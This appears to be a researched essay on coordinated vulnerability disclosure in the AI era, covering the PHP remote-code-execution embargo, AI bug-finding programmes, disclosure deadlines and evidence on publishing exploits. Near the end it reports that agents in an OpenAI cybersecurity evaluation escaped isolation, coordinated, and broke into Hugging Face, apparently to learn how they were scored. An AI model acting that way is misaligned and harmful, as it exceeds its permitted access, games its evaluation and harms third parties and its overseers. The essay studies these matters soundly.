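The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one flaw back to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs of it while fixing something else. The security team suspected an attacker might be able to use it but couldn't show how. Every possible repair had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons maintained by others. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stopped and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

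On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects find and repair flaws. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack based on the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. The rediscovery is striking, but OpenAI and Calif were working on the same programme and Calif was using an OpenAI model, so two unconnected attackers might not have found the flaw so close together.

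The repair then became the Foundation's top priority, and its developers eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. They also had to prepare the distributors who pass PHP on to users. Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the project publishes only source code. Companies and volunteers turn this into packages for different operating systems, and others build on those packages. The team gave distributors the patch in advance, helped adapt it for old, unsupported versions of PHP, and worked with companies such as Cloudflare on filters that could block attacks on sites that hadn't updated.

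Secrecy broke down in the final days. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that rumours appeared online and that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, which kept circulating after Calif deleted it. PHP brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. That morning Chainguard, a company that distributes secure versions of open-source software, published the fix more than six hours before everyone else, so attackers could study it while most users had no patch.

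Barnes (2026) writes in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that Chainguard's chief executive justified breaking the embargo by citing reports of exploits, which Barnes finds unconvincing. The Foundation had checked several supposed exploits the previous evening and found none that worked. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, which was also before the rumours spread. Somebody may have rediscovered a flaw, or one of the many people who knew about it may have leaked it.

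The repair took 71 days from Calif's report. A 60-day limit would have made the flaws public on 10 October, 11 days before a patch existed. A 30-day limit would have done so on 10 September, or on 24 September with Anthropic's usual extension, though Anthropic can adjust its deadlines for exceptionally complex repairs. A stricter deadline seems unlikely to have made the developers work much faster after 11 August. A deadline might have helped in 2024, when the team had none and couldn't choose between imperfect repairs.

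OpenAI drew a more general plan from the case. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published on the day of the PHP release, describes two months of work with maintainers, researchers and security companies. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the plan's five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and write a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around it.
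2. Organisations that need time to protect others, such as distributors and hosting companies, get early notice.
3. The group informs governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, more distributors and operators hear about the flaw.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

Maintainers decide who hears about a flaw early, based on what an organisation can do to protect others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. The plan makes sense for software as widespread as PHP, but each stage adds people who could leak the flaw. OpenAI has also not settled the main question, how long the windows should be, and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for their views.

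Publishing the patch didn't end the danger either. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions the project no longer supports. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. A disclosure deadline of any length would not protect systems that are never patched.

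### Counting repairs

Anthropic publishes figures that help to show whether repair is keeping up more generally. Anthropic (2026) counts the flaws that its models have found in open-source software, much of it with the model behind Project Glasswing. These were the totals on 2 November:

| What Anthropic counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from its models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms have reviewed | 6,376 |
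| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers after an outside review | 1,862 |
| Reports direct to maintainers, without that review | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers have acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 629 |

Most of the 37,966 candidates in the table are not established flaws, so the 629 repairs do not mean that under 2 per cent of flaws were repaired. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they reviewed, but they concentrate on the most serious cases, and the rate may be lower for the rest. The 94 per cent also includes real bugs that somebody else had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

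Maintainers have received 5,087 reports. Nearly two-thirds skipped the outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings, and these may include false positives. Anthropic drew the other 1,862 from the 6,009 confirmed flaws. Some of the remaining confirmed flaws are duplicates, but many are real bugs that Anthropic and its partners haven't had the capacity to report.

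The more useful figure is 629 known patches for 5,087 reports, or about 12 per cent. As with Anthropic's May figures, this makes maintainers look slower than they are, because the count probably misses some patches and many reports are recent. Suppose Anthropic sent 1,000 reports a month and maintainers patched each one after three months. After five months, they would have patched 2,000 of 5,000, or 40 per cent, even though no repair was late. A better measure would be how many of one month's reports had a patch after 30, 60 and 90 days.

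Even so, 629 is small compared with the 4,458 reported flaws that have no known patch. And a patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, regardless of how many users have installed it.

About three weeks after Anthropic began publishing a ledger of individual flaws, Garrity criticised the company's handling of its deadlines. By then, ten flaws had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and another 168 would reach it within a month. Garrity also found the policy confusing. In one passage, Anthropic promised to share details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, while in another it said it would wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The passages may refer to different amounts of detail, but the policy doesn't make this clear, and the new version repeats both statements with shorter periods.

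Garrity calculated that, at the pace of those first weeks, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send all its candidates to maintainers. The pace has since improved. By November the number of reports had more than tripled from 1,596, while the number of candidates had grown by about two-thirds.

The complaint about deadlines has held up better. When Anthropic announced its shorter limits in November, it admitted that some high- and critical-severity flaws were past the existing 90-day deadline and still unpublished, but didn't say how many. It gave the maintainers another 30 days and said it would publish the reports starting on 1 January 2027. Waiting may well have protected some users, but maintainers who have watched Anthropic miss a 90-day limit have some reason to doubt that it will enforce a 30-day one.

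### The people who do the repairs

Most of the delay comes from work that models haven't yet taken over. A maintainer has to reproduce the problem, decide whether it matters, write a patch that doesn't break anything else and prepare a release. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) reports that the team, made up of volunteers and paid developers, published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and mid-October. In the same period it closed 106 other reports, about seven for every published flaw, because they described no vulnerability, repeated an earlier report or couldn't be reproduced. A backlog remained.

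AI has made reports much easier to write but not much easier to reject. Daubois notes that ruling out an imaginary crash described in a raw model answer takes as long as confirming a real bug. The PHP team uses an OpenAI model to test claims and group reports with the same cause, but a person still makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch. GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, also now takes weeks to review some security advisories, which delays projects that rely on it for official vulnerability numbers.

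Large programmes can accidentally add to maintainers' load. In November Anthropic lowered its count of reports, partly because many duplicated its own earlier findings. Anthropic says it now agrees on a pace with a project before sending many findings, and includes a suggested patch where it can. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), which introduced its programme in June, OpenAI similarly promises that security engineers will check findings first. A maintainer who receives a confirmed flaw and a good draft patch can skip several steps.

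### Whether secrecy is still worth the trouble

Some maintainers have concluded that they should stop treating AI-found flaws as secrets. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, argues that maintainers owed researchers a quick answer because researchers offered two scarce things, a discovery nobody else had made and confidentiality until the fix was ready. Now maintainers and attackers can both get similar findings from a model, so confidentiality matters much less, and the scarce skill is telling real flaws from false ones. Valsorda had thought the data-transfer project curl went too far when it stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, but could no longer find a good argument against the pause.

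On the mailing list where Lang wrote, the maintainer Jeremy Stanley said he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to give up on embargoes. In an embargo, everyone who knows about a flaw agrees to keep it secret until a shared release date. In the same discussion, Coopersmith (2026) pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several internet address servers who seemed to agree with Stanley.

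In a message that Greg KH (2026) quotes, the developer Willy Tarreau said he had already started removing unneeded details from the notes that accompany a fix, then releasing the fix without an embargo. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this also hides security fixes from the people who package the software for others. They can't read every change to every project, so they may miss an urgent fix.

Valsorda's argument is strongest for flaws that any decent model can find. But he concedes in a footnote that not quite everyone can run the best models yet. He expects freely available ones to catch up in one to three months, which is about as long as the windows under dispute. A flaw that only the newest models can find may therefore stay secret for 30 days, and perhaps for 60. The PHP flaws seem to have stayed out of public view for about eight weeks after Wiz became the third team to report the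 problem, while defenders prepared patches and filters for much of the web.

Red Hat still uses embargoes and bases them on trust, which it calls "the currency of an embargo". It keeps to the terms others have set and publishes the flaw and the fix together on the agreed date. If the information leaks, it treats the embargo as broken and publishes at once so that customers know about the risk. Relying on trust gives companies a good reason to keep an embargo, since those that break one may not be told about the next flaw. It doesn't address the risk of rediscovery, because an attacker who finds the flaw independently isn't bound by the embargo.

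In CX Today's *Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap as Exploitation Hits “Minus Seven Days”*, Red Hat executive Danen answers that worry differently, arguing that if attackers strike a week before a flaw is public, the patch "almost doesn't matter" and other defences have to stop them. If a company has limited what each of its systems can reach, it can wait longer to install a patch.

### Whether shorter deadlines speed up repairs

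Suppose a vendor takes 80 days to repair a flaw under a 90-day limit. At the illustrative rate used earlier, somebody else will know about the flaw for an average of about 20 of those days. If a 30-day limit makes the vendor finish in 30 days, the average falls to about three. But if the vendor still takes 80 days, the flaw is public for the last 50, and the average rises to about 53. The shorter limit lowers the average only if it gets the vendor to finish by about day 47.

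The answer depends heavily on the rate of rediscovery. At RAND's 2017 rate, somebody else would know about the flaw for an average of only half a day under the 90-day limit, so the vendor would have to finish almost exactly on day 30 for the change to be worthwhile. Both calculations also favour short deadlines too much, because they treat every rediscovery as if an attacker had made it and count a day when one outsider knows about a flaw as being as bad as a day when everyone does.

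Neither of the new 30-day limits has taken effect, so nobody knows yet how vendors will respond. When Project Zero changed its timing in 2020, vendors wrote patches at about the same speed as before. Cutting the limit from 90 days to 30 is a far bigger change, but large companies can hire engineers, use models to draft patches and update their own products automatically. Project Zero's schedule seems reasonable for them, and with a year or more of warning they have little excuse for being unprepared.

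The case is much weaker for a small open-source project with a backlog. A deadline doesn't give its maintainers more time, and if it makes them rush, they may break the software or fix only part of the problem. The PHP developers could drop everything else for two months because the Foundation paid them full-time, and few projects have anyone in that position. Anthropic's extensions are therefore sensible, provided it publishes when they run out.

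Publishing a flaw before a patch is ready does less harm if users can protect themselves in some other way. Two days after the October release, PHP's developers disclosed another flaw that could let an attacker run code, and recommended switching off the setting it depended on. They were still preparing the patch on 19 November, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). Anyone who had followed the advice for the earlier flaws had already switched the setting off.

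## Whether published attacks help defenders or attackers more

A finder who publishes can release three things. Suppose an AI assistant sometimes leaks its users' contact lists. The finder can announce that the flaw exists, so customers know to disconnect their address books. The finder can also publish the technical details, which let engineers at other companies check their own products for the same weakness. Or the finder can release a working tool that anybody can run to test an assistant or steal contacts from it.

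People who support publication are often thinking of announcing an attack or describing its details, while people who oppose it are usually worried about releasing a tool. Evidence about one of these doesn't settle the argument about another, and most studies don't separate all three.

### After publication in ordinary software

Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006) estimated in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* how often attackers targeted software flaws that were secret, public but unpatched, or patched. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. Critics of publication would expect the opposite. One plausible explanation is that users protected themselves once they learned of the flaws.

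The effect of a patch depended on whether the flaw was already public. When a vendor patched a public flaw, attacks fell at first but gradually rose again later. When it patched an undisclosed flaw, attacks spiked before declining, apparently because attackers learned of the flaw from the patch and could use it against anyone who hadn't installed the update.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that finders had disclosed fully with flaws that finders had first reported to a limited group. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their article for an LSE blog. These systems raise an alert when network traffic looks like an attack. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms, but they ended sooner, and the total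 number of attacks was about the same.

The same total number of alerts doesn't mean the same harm, because an alert records an attempt, not a successful break-in. A thousand attempts in the first week, when few firms have a patch, will probably do more damage than a thousand attempts six months later. But Mitra and Ransbotham thought attackers gave up sooner because full disclosure had made defenders act faster. They inferred this from the attackers' behaviour and declined to conclude that limited disclosure was better.

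They also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when security staff had many other vulnerabilities to deal with. If this still holds, the large number of AI-found vulnerabilities in 2026 has made immediate publication more dangerous than the older averages suggest.

Other evidence favours private reports. In some schemes, a company pays researchers for their discoveries and discloses them privately at first. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) examined two years of alerts and found that attacks on flaws disclosed this way came later and were fewer, though attackers were just as likely to exploit the flaws eventually. The later journal version concluded that the risk of exploitation was lower too. The finding of fewer attacks looks more reliable, since it appeared in both versions. But the companies choose which flaws to buy, so those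 flaws may have differed from the others from the start.

### Working exploits

None of these studies isolates the effect of releasing a working exploit. In 2021, the security company Kenna commissioned a study of that question, the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*. It covered almost 60,000 vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2020 and included repair records from nearly 500 organisations.

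Exploit code was public for 6.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities, attackers had used 3.7 per cent, and 1.3 per cent were in both groups. So attackers used a fifth of the flaws that had public exploit code (1.3 ÷ 6.5), but fewer than 3 per cent of the others (2.4 ÷ 93.5). Among the flaws attackers used, there was nearly 15 times as much activity involving those with public code, across six times as many organisations.

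Selection probably explains some of that difference. People tend to write exploits for flaws in popular products, which attackers would want to target anyway, and sometimes write them because attacks have already begun. The figures are strong evidence that public exploit code predicts widespread attacks, but weaker evidence of how many of those attacks it causes.

The report's main conclusion was that releasing an exploit before the patch harms defenders, because it brings attacks forward by an average of 98 days. However, the Cyentia Institute counted those days from the patch's release. For example, attackers might start using each of two flaws 60 days after its discovery, while the vendor patches one on day 30 and the other on day 90. Attacks would then start 30 days after the first patch and 30 days before the second, a 60-day difference even though the attackers moved at the same speed.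 An exploit is more likely to precede the patch when the patch is slow, so some of the 98 days may reflect slow vendors instead of faster attackers.

The report also tested two ways in which early exploits might help defenders. One was by making organisations install fixes sooner, but organisations took 63 days on average when the exploit came before the patch and 53 when the patch came first. That comparison has a similar weakness, because the count starts when the vulnerability becomes public and so can include time before a patch existed. It also doesn't show how quickly vendors wrote their patches, which supporters of early publication hope to speed up.

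Early exploits might instead have only made attacks easier to see, because security companies could use the code to write detection rules. If so, a new rule should have revealed a burst of existing attacks. But less than 0.2 per cent of all detected activity fell on the first day of a rule, and the rules came out later when the exploit preceded the patch. This is better evidence that early exploits don't help defenders, though it doesn't show how much they help attackers.

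### What carries over to AI systems

These studies suggest that publication speeds up both attackers and defenders. Whether that is good for users depends on how quickly defences reach them, which varies widely even in ordinary software. According to the Cyentia Institute, organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their vulnerabilities in Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP. Defences can reach users of hosted chatbots faster than either of these. They may reach users of downloaded models more slowly than Linux fixes do, because developers can't reach the downloaded copies.

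The larger difference is that many AI flaws have no complete fix. Supporters of full disclosure could accept Mitra and Ransbotham's results because attacks ended sooner as well as starting sooner. If nobody can stop a jailbreak, publishing it may make attacks start sooner without making them end sooner.

Publication can still help people decide what to do about a risk they can't remove. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LAION-5B, a huge collection of images that turned out to contain child sexual abuse material. Its creators took it offline, but that didn't change the models already trained on it. The companies behind those models had to choose between retraining them and accepting the risk, and they could make that choice only because somebody had disclosed the problem.

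Attacks on AI systems are also harder to count. Security companies can recognise many software attacks in network traffic, which is how researchers got billions of alerts to count. A jailbreak is ordinary text that a user sends to a chatbot over an encrypted connection, so often only the developer can count attempts. Outside researchers can't repeat Mitra and Ransbotham's study for jailbreaks unless developers share their logs.

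### Criminal use of AI hacking tools

Without such data, the evidence on AI is mostly individual cases, and reports of them don't always distinguish what criminals did from what they said they did.

HexStrike-AI is an open-source tool, built to strengthen defences, that can direct more than 150 specialised AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reported that within hours of the tool's release, people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws. The Hacker News (2025) added that some claimed to have exploited three Citrix flaws with it and were offering apparently vulnerable systems to others.

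That shows that criminals were interested in the tool, but not that it worked for them. Someone selling access to hacked systems has a reason to exaggerate. Yet the OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, presents the breaches as established fact. A researcher who counted such entries would overestimate the amount of confirmed misuse.

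The evidence is better for CyberStrikeAI, another open-source tool, which combines more than 100 security programs. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, Amazon observed a campaign against FortiGate devices, which protect company networks, in 55 countries. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that a server involved in the campaign was running the tool and had exchanged traffic with a FortiGate device. This evidence doesn't rely on the attacker's word, but it doesn't show how much of the campaign the tool carried out.

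Team Cymru also found 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February. It took this as a sign of growing use by attackers, but legitimate security testers may have been using some of the addresses. It is also unclear whether CyberStrikeAI was made for defenders. Its developer describes it as a platform for security testing, while Team Cymru believes the developer has some ties to the Chinese government.

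The attacker exploited exposed management ports and weak passwords, and no FortiGate vulnerabilities, according to a statement by Amazon's CJ Moses quoted by The Hacker News (2026). The attacker had limited skills and used several commercial AI services to compensate. No vulnerability disclosure policy would have prevented this campaign. Restrictions on tools might have made it harder, but the attacker could presumably have replaced CyberStrikeAI with another tool.

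In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had an exploit for a secret flaw. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), a group had used AI to write a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that the vendor hasn't had a chance to fix. The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a popular administration tool. The group planned to use it on a large scale, but its own mistakes probably interfered, and Google warned the vendor, which released a patch. Larsen's *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026) described this as the first time Google's threat analysts had identified a criminal using a zero-day exploit that they believed AI had helped to develop.

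All three cases are about using AI to attack ordinary software and networks. They offer no evidence on whether criminals have benefited from the jailbreaks and prompt injections that academics publish.

### Publication and better defences

The benefits of publishing attacks on AI are about as hard to demonstrate as the harms. The fixes that followed the research on model stealing and data poisoning aren't evidence that publication helped, because the companies and maintainers acted on private warnings before the research was public.

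Publication deserves more credit for the responses from Windsurf and the Glaze team, though Windsurf only promised fixes and another group broke Glaze again the following year.

Defenders benefit most clearly when technical details are published for other researchers. Adversarial training, for example, depends on knowing how the best attacks work, though it is impractical for the largest models. The case that publication helps defenders would be more convincing if a defence in public use became measurably better at resisting new attacks, as well as the published one, after someone published an attack on it.

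### What researchers disclose

To see how researchers handle these choices in practice, Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language-processing systems.

| What the paper did | Share of 80 papers |
|---|---|
| Reported coordinated disclosure | 0% |
| Mentioned possible misuse | 37% |
| Discussed ethics at all | 49% |
| Released code | 64% |

Some of the researchers had nobody obvious to tell. Many had attacked models they had trained themselves or old public ones such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. Lent and colleagues think it would still have made sense to tell Google, because companies continue to use BERT. They also found that papers that attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, didn't mention telling the developers. Some researchers may have done so without reporting it in their papers.

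The sample also provides little evidence about jailbreaks. Lent and colleagues searched for terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", and excluded papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, which is the form in which many attacks on chatbots first appear. They praise the handling of disclosure in the model-stealing paper by Carlini and colleagues, but that paper was outside the sample.

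They give a practical reason why researchers rarely give developers notice. AI researchers are under pressure to test an attack on as many models as possible. Testing mostly takes computing power, but notifying each developer requires a personal exchange. A researcher who tests 30 models can run the experiments overnight and then spend weeks on correspondence.

Lent and colleagues complain that 36 per cent of the papers came with no code, or with only a broken link or an empty folder. They argue that attackers will always find time to rebuild a published attack, while defenders are busy with other work and need something they can run. They recommend that researchers give developers 60 to 90 days' notice, then release code where appropriate and explain the decision in the paper.

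That argument is persuasive for skilled attackers, but less persuasive for the much larger number who can run a program and couldn't write one. The Cyentia Institute's figures suggest that these less skilled attackers matter, since attacks reach far more organisations when exploit code is public. A researcher could give the code to the developers of affected products and to other researchers who ask for it, while publishing enough detail for everyone else to understand the weakness.

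### When a test causes the damage

Attack research can also hurt people before anyone publishes it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

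OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on that claim.

The evaluation had a defensive purpose, since a developer needs to know how well its models can attack before it decides who may use them. But disclosure rules cover what researchers do with a discovery, so they would not have protected Hugging Face from the test itself. Security researchers are expected to get explicit consent before testing systems that run on somebody else's computers, as Lent and colleagues note, but the owner has no chance to refuse when agents escape from a test.

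Careful researchers plan for such harm. Lent and colleagues describe a project by Singla and colleagues that scanned Ukraine's critical infrastructure during the war with Russia. The team designed its scans not to interrupt anyone's traffic, let people opt out, protected the sensitive data it collected, and worked with a charity to warn the Ukrainian authorities before publishing. An evaluation with a thousand autonomous agents also needs barriers that hold when the agents try to get past them, because the people running it don't choose each action.

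### Withholding when models can find the flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only from attackers who wouldn't otherwise learn of it, and there are fewer of those attackers as AI makes flaws easier to rediscover. AI also makes it harder to disclose some details of a flaw without giving away the rest. When Madhavapeddy told DeepSeek roughly what kind of flaw to look for, he soon had a working exploit. For someone with a good model, the announcement of a flaw may now be nearly as useful as a tool that exploits it.

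This doesn't necessarily make publication harmless. Better models let some people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could apply a discovery but not make it, find the flaw on their own. But they also let less skilled people make use of a published description. Some invented numbers for 100 criminal groups show how the balance might change:

| AI available to criminals | Could find the flaw alone | Could use a published description | Added by publication |
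|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Moderately capable | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Highly capable | 75 | 85 | 10 |

In this example, publishing becomes more dangerous as models improve, then much less dangerous once most groups can find the flaw on their own. Nobody knows which row is closest to the present, and the answer will differ between flaws. A simple mistake in popular software is probably near the bottom row already, while a new way of attacking a model's training may still be near the top.

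The case for continuing to withhold working tools is stronger. The criminals Google caught had AI and a flaw that nobody else seemed to know about, but they apparently made mistakes that ruined their exploit. A tested public tool would have spared them those mistakes. The attacker in the FortiGate campaign also relied heavily on what other people had built.

Researchers can sometimes help defenders without releasing an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra effort into defensive tools and publishing those. For the leaking assistant, one such tool could check a company's settings and warn if they allow the leak, without sending the assistant any malicious text. An attacker could still study the tool for clues, but would have to work out the attack from them.

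### The missing comparison

To measure the effect of publication properly, researchers would have to publish some flaws, withhold similar ones and follow both groups over time. Nobody seems to have done this for AI. The studies of ordinary software compare flaws that finders and companies had already decided to treat differently, often for reasons that also affect how many attacks follow. For example, a finder may publish at once because the vendor is slow or because attacks have begun. A comparison that ignores this will count attacks that would have happened anyway as effects of publication.

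A developer could run a fairer test with low-risk jailbreaks that it has already blocked as well as it can. It might take 200 similar reports, publish full technical details of a random half, and announce only that the others exist. Over the next six months it would count how many accounts tried each jailbreak, how often it worked, and how soon other companies blocked it. Choosing at random would make the two groups similar apart from publication. Because the developer has an interest in the result, it would have to let outside researchers check its logs. The test should exclude jailbreaks that could help with weapons.

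A rougher version of the test will soon be possible for ordinary software. Serious flaws that Anthropic reports in December 2026 have a 90-day limit on secrecy, while those it reports in January 2027 have a 30-day limit. The two groups of flaws should be similar. If Anthropic enforces both limits and records when each patch and each known attack appeared, researchers could see whether the shorter limit led to faster repairs, more attacks or both.
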